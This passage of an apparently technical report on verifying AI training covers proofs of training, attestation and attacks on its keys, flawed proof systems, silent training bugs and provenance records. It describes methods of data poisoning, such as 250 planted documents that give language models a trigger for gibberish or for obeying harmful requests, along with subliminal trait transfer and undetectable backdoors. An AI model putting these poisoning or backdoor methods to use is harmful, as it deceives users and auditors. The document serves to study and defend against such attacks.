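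To check floating-point arithmetic, the proof splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and tests whether the chip followed the standard rounding rules. This takes about 90 small equations for each multiplication and addition. A single matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B would need about 50 trillion equations, which is too many for current systems, so the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰, and this chance rises as the share of wrong entries falls.

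Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run with a budget of $100 million. Only one part of this rests on end-to-end measurements, and those come from a much smaller model:

| Part of the system | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
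| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes faster software |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | below 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving the selected calculations | about 0.33% | Estimate |

The measured overhead rose with the length of the text the model processed at once, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The test also left out a common technique for very large models, in which several GPUs share the work of each layer. The repeatable settings for that technique cut communication speed between GPUs by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think new software could avoid the loss, but they have not built it.

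The estimate for proofs assumes many small checks and only ten complete training steps. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Complete proofs would cost $14 million for 1,000 steps, or 14% of the training budget, and $1.4 billion for all 100,000. The proposal therefore gives up the main advantage of a full proof of training, its coverage of every step. If 1% of the steps are bad and the auditor samples 1,000, the chance of missing every bad step is about 0.004%. If only one step is bad, the same sample has a 1% chance of including it.

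The odds are much better for claims about the total amount of computing. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and regulators depend on developers to report the figure. Suppose a developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks Q randomly chosen inputs. The chance of finding an undeclared one is

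$$\Pr[\text{detect}] = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

If the developer used twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99% chance of detection. If the developer used 10% more than declared, the auditor needs 49 checks for the same chance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all the checks for such a claim would cost $15,000 to $25,000. But if someone slips 250 poisoned documents into a billion clean ones, the data used barely exceeds the data declared, and a 99% chance of detection would take about 18 million checks.

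Honest trainers could also fail the audit. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. A run of this size takes about 10 million GPU hours, so it would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. The auditor would need a way to tell these errors from cheating, and a dishonest trainer could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

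The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, or the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge both are increasingly important for the most capable models, and expect to add them without redesigning the system. They are less certain about the backward pass, because nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic. If that proved fundamentally infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Their estimate of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept assumes that nobody finds such an obstacle.

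### Hardware attestation

Attestation avoids the cost of a proof by relying on a chip. A common version uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and the TPM adds the hash to a register:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

The record of the software a server loads is a hash chain, so changing any component changes the final value. The server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM) signs that value together with a random number from the checker, so the server can't reuse an old signature. The checker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM and compares the value with the one the approved software should produce.

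*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype that applies this method to fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, developed it with the security company Mithril Security. The TPM first records the software on the machine, then ties the training data and procedure to the finished weights in a signed certificate. A user can hash a copy of the data to check whether it matches the data named in the certificate.

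Aguirre and Millet write that a checker could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They contradict this in their list of limitations, which includes poisoned models and datasets as problems the project has yet to address. If the declared data contained poisoned examples, AICert would certify them with the rest. The prototype also covers only fine-tuning, runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and accepts only data publicly available online. No third party had audited it when they published.

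An attestation is also less direct evidence than a proof. It identifies the software that the machine loaded, and the checker infers that this software produced the result. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take control of the running program, the start-up measurements stay the same. Walfish and Blumberg caution that attestation requires a chain of trust that may not exist. The checker has to trust the chip's design, the factory, the handling of the keys and every program that takes a measurement. A company that rents computers from a large cloud provider may accept this, but it is harder to accept for a government that suspects the country where the chips were made.

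### The 2025 attacks on attestation keys

More advanced systems do not require users to trust the whole server. Intel and AMD make processors that can run a program in a protected area and encrypt its memory, so that even the server's owner should not be able to read or change it. A remote user can use the processor's attestation to verify that the program is running in such an area.

WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks published in autumn 2025, broke this arrangement. Researchers placed a small device between the processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing through. The same content at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can falsely attest that a program on an ordinary computer is running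 in a protected area. TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs, which depends on the processor's attestation.

Intel and AMD replied that attacks of this kind require physical access to the machine, which they do not claim to protect against. That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre, but much less reassuring for a check on training, because the developer under suspicion often owns the building and can open the machines. An auditor could seal the machines or install cameras, but then the evidence would also depend on the seals and cameras.

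Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues offer a similar choice. The auditor can install its own taps, or the trainer can use network cards that record the traffic and sign the result. The cards are easier to introduce because many clusters already have them, but they rely on attestation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the cards weaker against a powerful opponent and would use them only until auditors have enough taps.

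### When the checker is wrong

The security of a proof depends on the correctness of the proof system rather than on a secret stored in a chip. In an interactive proof, the checker chooses random positions to check after the trainer has committed to the transcript. Most practical systems remove this interaction with the Fiat–Shamir method, which derives the positions from a hash of the trainer's messages. The usual argument for its security treats the hash as perfectly random, but a real hash function is a known program, and the computation being proved can contain a copy of it.

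*How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes an attack on a proof system that uses a hash to choose which random positions to check. The attack relies on a program that computes the same hash. An attacker can use this program to work out the positions in advance and fit a false result to them. The checker then accepts the false result even though it has followed the published method correctly. The attack works for any choice of hash function. The paper also shows that any program can be rewritten so that it behaves exactly as before but allows a false proof of its output.

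The attacker must be able to choose how the program is written, and the result concerns a particular way of using the GKR protocol, so it does not show that existing proofs of training are false. It is still relevant because Xia and colleagues place most provers for large models in the same broad family. A checker who tests only what a program does could miss the rewritten version. It is safer for the checker to translate the program into equations independently, from a simple published description, than to accept the trainer's translation.

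Mistakes in the equations are a more ordinary danger. Suppose a proof needs to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2. The equations should require that 5 times the quotient plus the remainder equals 17, and that the remainder is less than 5. If the programmer forgets the second requirement, a dishonest prover can claim a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7, since 5 × 2 + 7 = 17. The checker will accept the wrong answer, and honest users may never notice the mistake because their proofs still pass.

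*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos et al., 2024) examines 141 real vulnerabilities in SNARKs, the general name for short proofs of this kind. Most of the flaws in the equations were missing requirements like the one in the division example. Such mistakes could occur in many places in a checker for floating-point training, because different types of GPU add and round numbers differently. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that each type currently needs its own hand-written rules. If a rule is too strict, the checker will reject honest training and the trainer will probably complain, but only someone trying to cheat has a reason to look for a rule that is too loose.

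## Training runs with faulty code: why they still verify

A replay check or a proof of training can work correctly and still accept a run with faulty code. The checker compares each recorded step with f, the training program that the trainer declared. If f contains a bug and the machine ran it as declared, every step matches f and the run passes.

### Why a complete check accepts the bug

Liu and Sharma's completeness theorem for Training Witnesses guarantees that an honest tape, the system's signed record of a run, passes for any declared f. The proof requires each recorded step to agree with f, but f need not lower the loss or do anything else its programmers intended.

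If a programmer types a plus sign where the gradient step needs a minus, the declared program will turn a weight of 0.50, with a slope of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, into 0.60 instead of 0.40. Since the check compares the tape with the declared program, 0.60 counts as valid and 0.40 as an invalid step. A trainer who quietly fixed the bug halfway through the run would therefore risk failing the check, while one who left it alone would pass.

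The verifier in Training Witnesses does not need to see f, so it may have no chance to spot the plus sign.

A verifier who trains a reference model, as in SciCheck, has the same problem if both parties use the same code. Nguyen and colleagues tested reversed slopes only as an attack by the trainer. If a bug in the shared code reversed some of the slopes, the gradient statistics would change in the same way in both runs, so comparing them would show nothing unusual, and the repeated segments would also match. The reference run could expose the bug only if the verifier wrote their own code from the blueprint's description.

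A plus sign instead of a minus sign in the gradient step would soon make the model visibly worse, and somebody would look for the cause. Many bugs are harder to notice. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, where 24.3% of the bugs produced wrong results without a crash.

### The gradient-accumulation error of October 2024

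A GPU often has too little memory to process a large batch at once. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into smaller ones, calculates a gradient for each, adds the gradients together, and updates the weights once. Apart from rounding, the result should be the same as if the program had processed the whole batch at once.

The loss of a language model is normally an average over tokens. Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct mean is

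$$\frac{10 \times 2.0 + 90 \times 1.0}{10 + 90} = 1.10$$

The faulty programs averaged the two means instead:

$$\frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.50$$

The faulty average also changed the training, because the gradient comes from it. Each of the 100 tokens should count for 1/100 of the total, but the faulty calculation counts a token in the short batch as 1/20 and a token in the long batch as 1/180, so the first has nine times as much influence on the update as the second.

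Daniel and Michael (2024), who make the fine-tuning package Unsloth, describe in *Bugs in LLM Training* how the error was found. Someone they name only as Zhaofeng first noticed the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Both found that the training loss was higher with accumulation than without it. Other researchers had seen the same effect when they added the gradients at higher precision, which counted against a popular explanation that rounding errors built up during the addition.

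Daniel and Michael trained a model with 16 texts per update and divided them into batches in five different ways. The loss rose with the number of batches per update. When they stopped dividing the loss by the number of tokens, all the loss curves coincided, which showed that the division was at fault. They also compared the weights from training with small batches to those from training with full batches. The distance between them grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of small batches increased, whereas they attributed a distance of only 0.0068 to rounding.

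According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), the error affected the training program in Transformers, the company's library of language models and other networks. Many other training programs relied on the same built-in loss functions. The corrected code sums the losses of all tokens and divides once by the total number of tokens. Most training frameworks had critical problems of this kind, according to muellerzr's *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024).

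Daniel and Michael went further and wrote that the error harmed everyone's training runs. Their own algebra shows an exception, since the two formulas agree when all the texts have the same length. They also prove that the faulty loss is always too high in a simple case, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. If the mean losses in the example are swapped, the faulty loss stays at 1.50, which is below the correct figure of 1.90.

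A perfect log of an affected run would have listed the texts in every small batch, the library version and a loss of 1.50. A checker who repeated the step with the same library would also have got 1.50. People found the error by comparing two ways of running the same training that should have given the same result, and a single log contains only one of them.

Fixing the formula in one place does not rule out similar mistakes elsewhere. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* corrects a bug that scaled down the gradient from only one pass through the model when the loss combined two. With four small batches, the gradient from the other pass would have counted four times as much as it should.

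### BLOOM-176B and GPT-3

A more expensive case involved BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025) reports that Hugging Face trained it in 2022 on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The software split the model's large layers between GPUs. The LayerNorm layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights, were too small to be worth splitting, so each GPU kept its own copy, and these copies should have stayed identical.

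The training used an optimizer from DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. The optimizer was meant to clip gradients, which means shrinking any gradient above a set limit. For the copied layers, a bug made it clip the gradient only on the first GPU. In a simplified example with one weight of 0.50, a gradient of 4, a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first GPU would change its copy of the weight to 0.40, while the others would change theirs to 0.10.

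The loss curve looked normal and there was no error message. The damage would become obvious only when somebody tried to merge the pieces into a single checkpoint and found several values for the same weight. The developers noticed it after 10 days, while investigating a different error. Jiang and colleagues say in their conference slides that diagnosis and repair took another 4 days, but different passages of their paper give 9 and 12 days.

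Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model to measure its effect. After 2,000 steps, merging the mismatched copies changed the loss on test data by 2.7%, and after 4,000 steps, by 4.7%.

If the log of the BLOOM run had included the weights on every GPU, it would have contained evidence of the bug from the first clipped step, because copies that should have been identical would have had different hashes. But a checker who only repeated the steps would have accepted the run, since the declared optimizer produces those same differences. A log with only the first GPU's copy would have contained no evidence of the mismatch.

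Before training GPT-3, OpenAI tried to remove text from the training data that also appeared in the tests it planned to use. It disclosed in its 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a bug in the filter left some of this overlap in the data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI instead searched each test for questions that might have leaked and compared the model's score on the whole test with its score on the clean questions.

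A perfect log would have contained the filter's code and the exact data it let through. Running the filter again would have produced the same data, with the same overlap with the test questions. To detect the bug, someone had to search the data for those questions. A complete record makes that search possible, but the checker has to know what to look for.

### When the compiler is at fault

A reviewer usually reads source code, but a chip runs a translation of it made by a program called a compiler. The compiler often rearranges or combines operations to save time. A mistake in the compiler can make correct source code give wrong results.

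In Training Witnesses, the declared f is the compiled program, so any compiler mistake becomes part of f. This is the right choice for checking what the machine did, but an auditor who has read only the source code has not seen the exact program that the tape certifies.

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. The faults were in these places:

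| Location of the fault | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The user's own code | 32% |
| The training framework | 32% |
| Mathematical operations | 12% |
| Hardware and its drivers | 12% |
| Compiler | 8% |
| Other | 4% |

Jiang and colleagues selected well-documented cases, so these shares may not match how often each type occurs in practice. Still, a developer who checks only its own code would miss most of the faults in the collection.

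One of the compiler errors was in PyTorch's torch.dynamo, which compiles parts of a program while it runs. It is supposed to recompile the program whenever an important condition changes, but it failed to check for one such condition. If the program ran a forward pass without a backward pass in one iteration, the model could stop updating. The developer might notice that the weights were not changing but, without a record of the loss at each step, would have trouble finding out when they had stopped.

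Repeating the steps might reveal this bug. A checker who starts a fresh program from a later checkpoint may get a newly compiled version that updates the weights normally. The result would then differ from what was logged. The trainer would look dishonest even though it had run the declared source code, because the outcome also depended on what the compiler had done earlier.

Hardware faults can show up in a replay. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) studied GPUs that silently produced wrong results during training at ByteDance. Chips that passed general stress tests often failed on particular training data, so the diagnostic system repeated the exact work that had triggered the failure. It handled 40 incidents. A bug in the declared code is harder to detect because it gives the same wrong answer on a healthy chip.

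In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) tried to link compiled code to its source by running a small C compiler inside a system that produces a proof of everything it executes. The proof shows that the agreed compiler turned the named source into the given output. The method worked on all 252 programs they tried, including 52 source files from two real cryptography libraries.

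The proof does not show that the compiler translates correctly. The trainer and the checker agree on a compiler beforehand, and the proof identifies it by a hash. If that compiler turns a minus into a plus, the proof will still be valid, just as it is with faulty training code. The prototype compiles ordinary C programs, which are much simpler than GPU programs.

### Checking against a specification instead

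A checker who does not use the trainer's code can catch coding errors that a replay misses. Suppose a specification says that the loss is the average over all tokens in the batch, and a second programmer writes a program from that sentence alone. In the accumulation example, the second program gives 1.10 but the log contains 1.50, so the check fails.

If the specification tells programmers to average the means of the small batches, both programs give 1.50 and the check passes. That answer is correct if each small batch is a single text and the developer wants every text to count equally. Fireworks AI, which offers training as a service, lets customers divide the accumulated gradient by the number of tokens or by the number of sequences. A checker cannot call either choice a bug without knowing what the customer wanted.

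Specifications can also be too vague. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a text of 10 tokens provides only 9 predictions. Two careful programmers who read "divide by the number of tokens" could get slightly different losses, because one might divide by 10 and the other by 9. According to the *Transformers documentation*, Hugging Face's current training program counts the predictions for this type of model.

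Wen and colleagues built Plumbline, a system used at Amazon that tests code against references the code did not produce. One check targets errors like the one from 2024 by recalculating the loss from the model's raw output and dividing by the token count across all the small batches. Another fills every weight with an invalid value before loading a model, so that any weight the loader skips is easy to see.

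A further check runs a single training step twice, once in the training framework on GPUs and once in the model's own published code on an ordinary processor. For each part of the model, it measures the difference between the two gradients:

$$s = \frac{\|g - g_{\text{ref}}\|}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

Here g is the framework's gradient and g_ref is the reference. Since separate programs round differently, the check must tolerate some difference between g and g_ref. Wen and colleagues measure how much the gradient varies between two identical runs, and how much the reference changes at lower precision. They allow a difference of up to four times the larger figure. If the two figures were 0.2% and 0.5%, the limit would be 2%, and a bug that changed the gradient by 1% would pass.

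In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to five new models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. This is strong evidence that ordinary testing leaves many mistakes in widely used training code, though it does not show how many Plumbline missed.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect a bug in code that the framework shares with the reference. The gradient check also uses only the first layers of each model to save computation. Plumbline checks that a full-size run followed its recipe and remained stable, but does not yet check whether the results agree with those of an earlier accepted run. A bug that appears only at full size and makes the model slightly worse could therefore go undetected.

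### Tests before training

Some faults can be detected before a long run begins. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs 18 checks on a single batch, typically in about a second. One check compares the untrained model's loss with the value expected from random guessing, which is about 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) for a model that chooses between ten classes. Another replaces one example in the batch and checks that the model's answers for the other examples don't change.

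The second check found a real bug in GCViT, an image model in a popular library. The model's predictions for one image depended on the other images in the batch. A replay with the same batches would have reproduced those predictions.

Gwardys also planted 17 types of silent bug in 191 models from families not used to develop the tool. The tool detected 78% of the planted bugs, compared with 40% for an older set of checks. But most of the planted bugs were of a kind that a test on one batch can reveal. The tool could detect only 3 of 28 real bugs from the programming site Stack Overflow, and only 3 of the 18 training errors that Jiang and colleagues had released.

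Many of the other errors involved several GPUs, the compiler or the framework, so they did not occur in the small test. Such tests take so little compute that every developer should run them, but passing them is weak evidence that a large run is correct.

### Invariants during training

An invariant is a rule that should hold throughout a run. A suitable invariant for BLOOM-176B was that all copies of a LayerNorm weight must be equal. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to find such rules automatically and check them while a model trains.

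TrainCheck records what happens inside training programs that are believed to work, such as official tutorials. It then generates candidate rules that fit these recordings and determines when each rule applies. For example, the rule about equal copies must not apply to the large layers, because each GPU holds a different piece of them. Finally, TrainCheck monitors a new run and reports any step that breaks a rule.

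Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors that they had reproduced, and it detected 18 of them within one training iteration. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. The libraries' developers or others confirmed all six, and three have since been fixed.

The usual warning signs of faulty training code are slow to appear and noisy. In one of the errors Jiang and colleagues studied, a program enlarged images to 1,024 pixels on each side instead of 224, which gave each image about 21 times as many pixels. The loss and accuracy still changed over time as in normal training. Each step took much longer, but the developer had no easy way of knowing how long a step should take.

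TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 errors that people had already diagnosed and that Jiang and colleagues could reproduce, so its detection rate for unknown errors may be lower. It targets violations of correct behaviour and does not try to judge choices such as an unsuitable learning rate. The quality of its rules also depends on the example programs it learns from. If every example had averaged the means of the small batches, nothing in the recordings would have marked that calculation as wrong.

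### Review and formal verification

Reading the code can reveal mistakes that no test was designed to find, if the reader knows what the code should do and looks in the right place. The accumulation error suggests that this can easily fail, because the code was public and somebody had noticed the problem in 2021, yet it still affected popular software three years later. Reading only the developers' own training script would not have revealed the bug in BLOOM-176B's training, because it was in the optimizer they had taken from DeepSpeed.

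Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) applied it to a part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run. The existing checker had about 5,000 lines of C code, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while writing down exactly what it should do. Some steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied, so an attacker could have got an unsafe program approved.

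They then wrote a replacement and proved that it accepts only valid arguments and uses memory safely. The proof assumes, among other things, that their mathematical descriptions of the C language and the rest of Linux are accurate and that the C compiler is correct. An error in any of these could make the real program behave differently from the proven one.

Verifying a training program in this way would be much harder. It depends on frameworks, mathematical libraries and compilers that change often, and its arithmetic rounds at almost every step. A developer could more realistically verify small parts with a clear purpose, such as the calculation that divides the loss. A proof would rule out coding errors in that calculation, but someone would still have to decide whether to divide by tokens or by texts.

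### Tracing a bug through the record

A provenance record becomes useful once somebody knows about a bug. When the accumulation error became public, a developer with dozens of models needed to know which ones it affected. The answer depended on the version of the training library, whether accumulation was switched on, and whether the small batches had different numbers of tokens. A good record includes all three details. Without one, the developer would have had to guess or retrain the models.

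The list of software versions is especially useful because a failure often appears far from its cause. Wen and colleagues cite a study of faults in the libraries that deep-learning programs depend on, which found that half the faults appeared in a different library from the one that had introduced them. On one company's training platform, diagnosing a serious failure took an average of 34.7 hours.

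Checkpoints can also show when the damage began. Suppose a developer has 1,000 checkpoints from a run with the BLOOM bug, including every GPU's copy of the LayerNorm weights. If the copies stay different once they diverge, a binary search can find the first bad checkpoint in about ten comparisons, and the developer can resume training from the one before it.

The developer can estimate how much a bug matters by repeating a stretch of training with the corrected code and comparing the results. This directly measures the bug's effect on that stretch. The effect on the finished model is harder to determine, because later training may reduce or increase the difference.

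An auditor who wants to check an old run needs the faulty software that produced it. If the auditor repeats a run from before October 2024 with the corrected library, the steps may no longer match, which would make an honest trainer appear to have cheated. The record should therefore identify the exact version that ran, and somebody should preserve a working copy of that version even after the fault is fixed.

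Old records can also reveal bugs that nobody knew about at the time. When Wen and colleagues diagnose a new fault, they look for the check that would have caught it using the fewest resources. If a human reviewer accepts the check, it becomes part of the next version of Plumbline, which then applies it to the stored records of earlier runs.

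## Accurate records of poor models and faulty tests

A model can turn out badly even if nobody altered its record, the machine ran the declared program, and the program had no bugs. The cause may be the training data, another model that produced the data, or the random numbers that started the run. Developers normally test the finished model for such faults, but tests miss some of them and can themselves be faulty.

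### Poisoned documents

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who plants suitable documents there can give a model a backdoor without access to the developer's computers. Researchers used to measure this danger by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controlled. Larger models seemed safer on that measure because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents.

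Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, and extra runs at the two smaller sizes used half or double that amount. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

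They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means each token is as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

In the largest model's data, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Their share of the smallest model's data was about twenty times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests,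 and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

A perfect provenance record of such a run would list all 250 documents with their correct hashes. Repeating the training steps would only confirm that the model had trained on them. An inspector who read a random sample of the data would probably find none of these documents, because they are so rare. A search for suspicious text could do better, but Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model a hidden response without including that response in the training text.

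The record becomes useful once somebody discovers the attack, because the developer can then look up where the documents came from and which other models trained on the same source. If the 250 documents are in random positions, the first comes up on average after about 0.4% of the run, so going back to a clean checkpoint would mean repeating nearly all of the training. Further training on clean text takes less compute, and in one of the experiments it slowly weakened the backdoor.

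Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more documents.

One of their results is encouraging for checkers who repeat a random sample of training steps, as in Training Witnesses. When poisoned examples made up a large part of each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate steps. The attack may therefore fail if a trainer packs the poisoned examples into a few steps to avoid detection.

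### Subliminal learning

Developers also train models on text written by other models. In 2025 Cloud and co-authors showed that such text can pass on a trait that has nothing to do with its content, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but when the experimenters ask for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

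Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights. A fondness for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites studies in which capabilities and backdoors passed between models in this way.

One explanation is that the teacher and student started from the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, and its fondness for cats is b. Teaching it to love cats raises b to 2, which changes its number answer from 2 to 3. A student that starts from the original weights and learns to answer 3 will raise both weights to 1.5. This also raises its fondness for cats to 1.5, although it trained only on numbers. If the student's fondness for cats were a − b instead, the same training would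 leave it unchanged.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a set of additional weights. It was strongest when that set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. They consider it a fragile artefact. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it even when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes or architectures, though it was usually much weaker in those cases.

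To measure this, Tang and colleagues compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median increase in that probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
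| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Nief and colleagues mainly studied chat models with 4 and 7 billion weights, while most of the models in the other study had 160 million and had not yet been trained to chat. Using a teacher from a different family probably reduces the risk, but does not remove it. In one case with different starting weights and data order, the probability rose by 61 points.

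A record that describes the data as "number sequences" and gives their hash would be accurate but would reveal none of this, and neither would reading the numbers. The record should also name the model that produced them, its version and the instructions it received. A developer could then avoid a teacher that shares an ancestor with the student, and could trace which models learned from a teacher if someone later found a fault in it. The record should go back several generations, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait had reached the first student in a chain of models, it faded only slowly.

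A complete record would name every model that wrote, selected or scored the training data, not just the author of each text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions a method in which the biased model writes nothing and only helps select existing examples. In another method, which Tang and colleagues tested, the student writes the training text itself and the teacher supplies only the probability of each possible next token, but the trait still passed to the student.

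The developer would still have to find out which traits the teacher has. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher's measured preference did not fully determine how much of it the student acquired. When they moved the statements about the favourite animal from the end of the teacher's training documents to the start, the teacher was about as biased, but the student acquired substantially less of the preference. The teacher's training record is therefore worth keeping too.

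### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires another company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor and sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps a few cents on the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The bank can test the model on past applications, but these will almost certainly not include the change.

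One version of the attack works with any model. The company adds a hidden check to the finished model, which reads the least important digits of each application and reverses the decision if they contain a valid digital signature. Nobody can feasibly forge the signature without the secret key, so nobody else can find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original, however many they test.

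Provenance is a good defence here. The hidden check is not part of the declared program, so the declared training could not have produced the altered model. The bank could discover the alteration by comparing the delivered model with the last checkpoint in a verified record. It might also find the check by looking inside the model, since this version is guaranteed to stay secret only from people who can just submit applications and read the answers.

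Another version, which gets past both of these defences, applies to random Fourier features, a method much simpler than a modern neural network. The program draws many sets of random numbers, uses each set to turn an application into a value on a wave, and then learns how much weight to give each value. The dishonest company runs exactly the agreed program and data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Using the pattern, it can change the model's decision on any application by slightly altering that application.

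Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect this backdoor, even if the company hands over the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which turns the construction into a working program, notes that this assumption is a conjecture. If it holds, the statistical test of starting weights in proof-of-learning would not detect such a backdoor, because the numbers pass every efficient test of randomness.

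A provenance record can close this gap if it shows where the random numbers came from. The bank could supply them, the company could prove that it drew them correctly, or several parties could generate them together. Suppose the bank, the company and a regulator each commit to a digit and then reveal 7, 4 and 8. They add the digits and keep the last digit of the total, which is 9. Because they all committed first, nobody could change a digit after seeing the others, and the result is random if at least one of them chose at random. With longer numbers, the result can serve as the seed for the whole run. The parties also need a rule for anyone who refuses to reveal a number after seeing the rest.

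This remedy suits a company that supplies only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the problem is much harder if the bank also relies on the company's expertise, because the company may then choose the training method too.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, which is broader than its proofs support. The backdoor that works with any model is hidden only from people who cannot inspect the model's internals, and the one that stays hidden under full inspection was shown for just two simple types of model. Nobody has shown that tampering with the random numbers used in training is enough to plant such a backdoor in a large language model.

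The bank can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. For example, it could add a little random noise to several copies of each application and use the most common decision. But the bank needs to know roughly how large a change the backdoor requires, and a company that expects the noise can design a backdoor to withstand it. A few more steps of training may not disable the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature version can survive them.

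### Proving a test score

A developer who reports a good test score may refuse to hand over the weights, so nobody else can check it. The zkLLMPoT system, which Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, proves the score without revealing the weights:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights.
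3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on those texts and proves that the score is correct.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is within the range.

The statement it proves is

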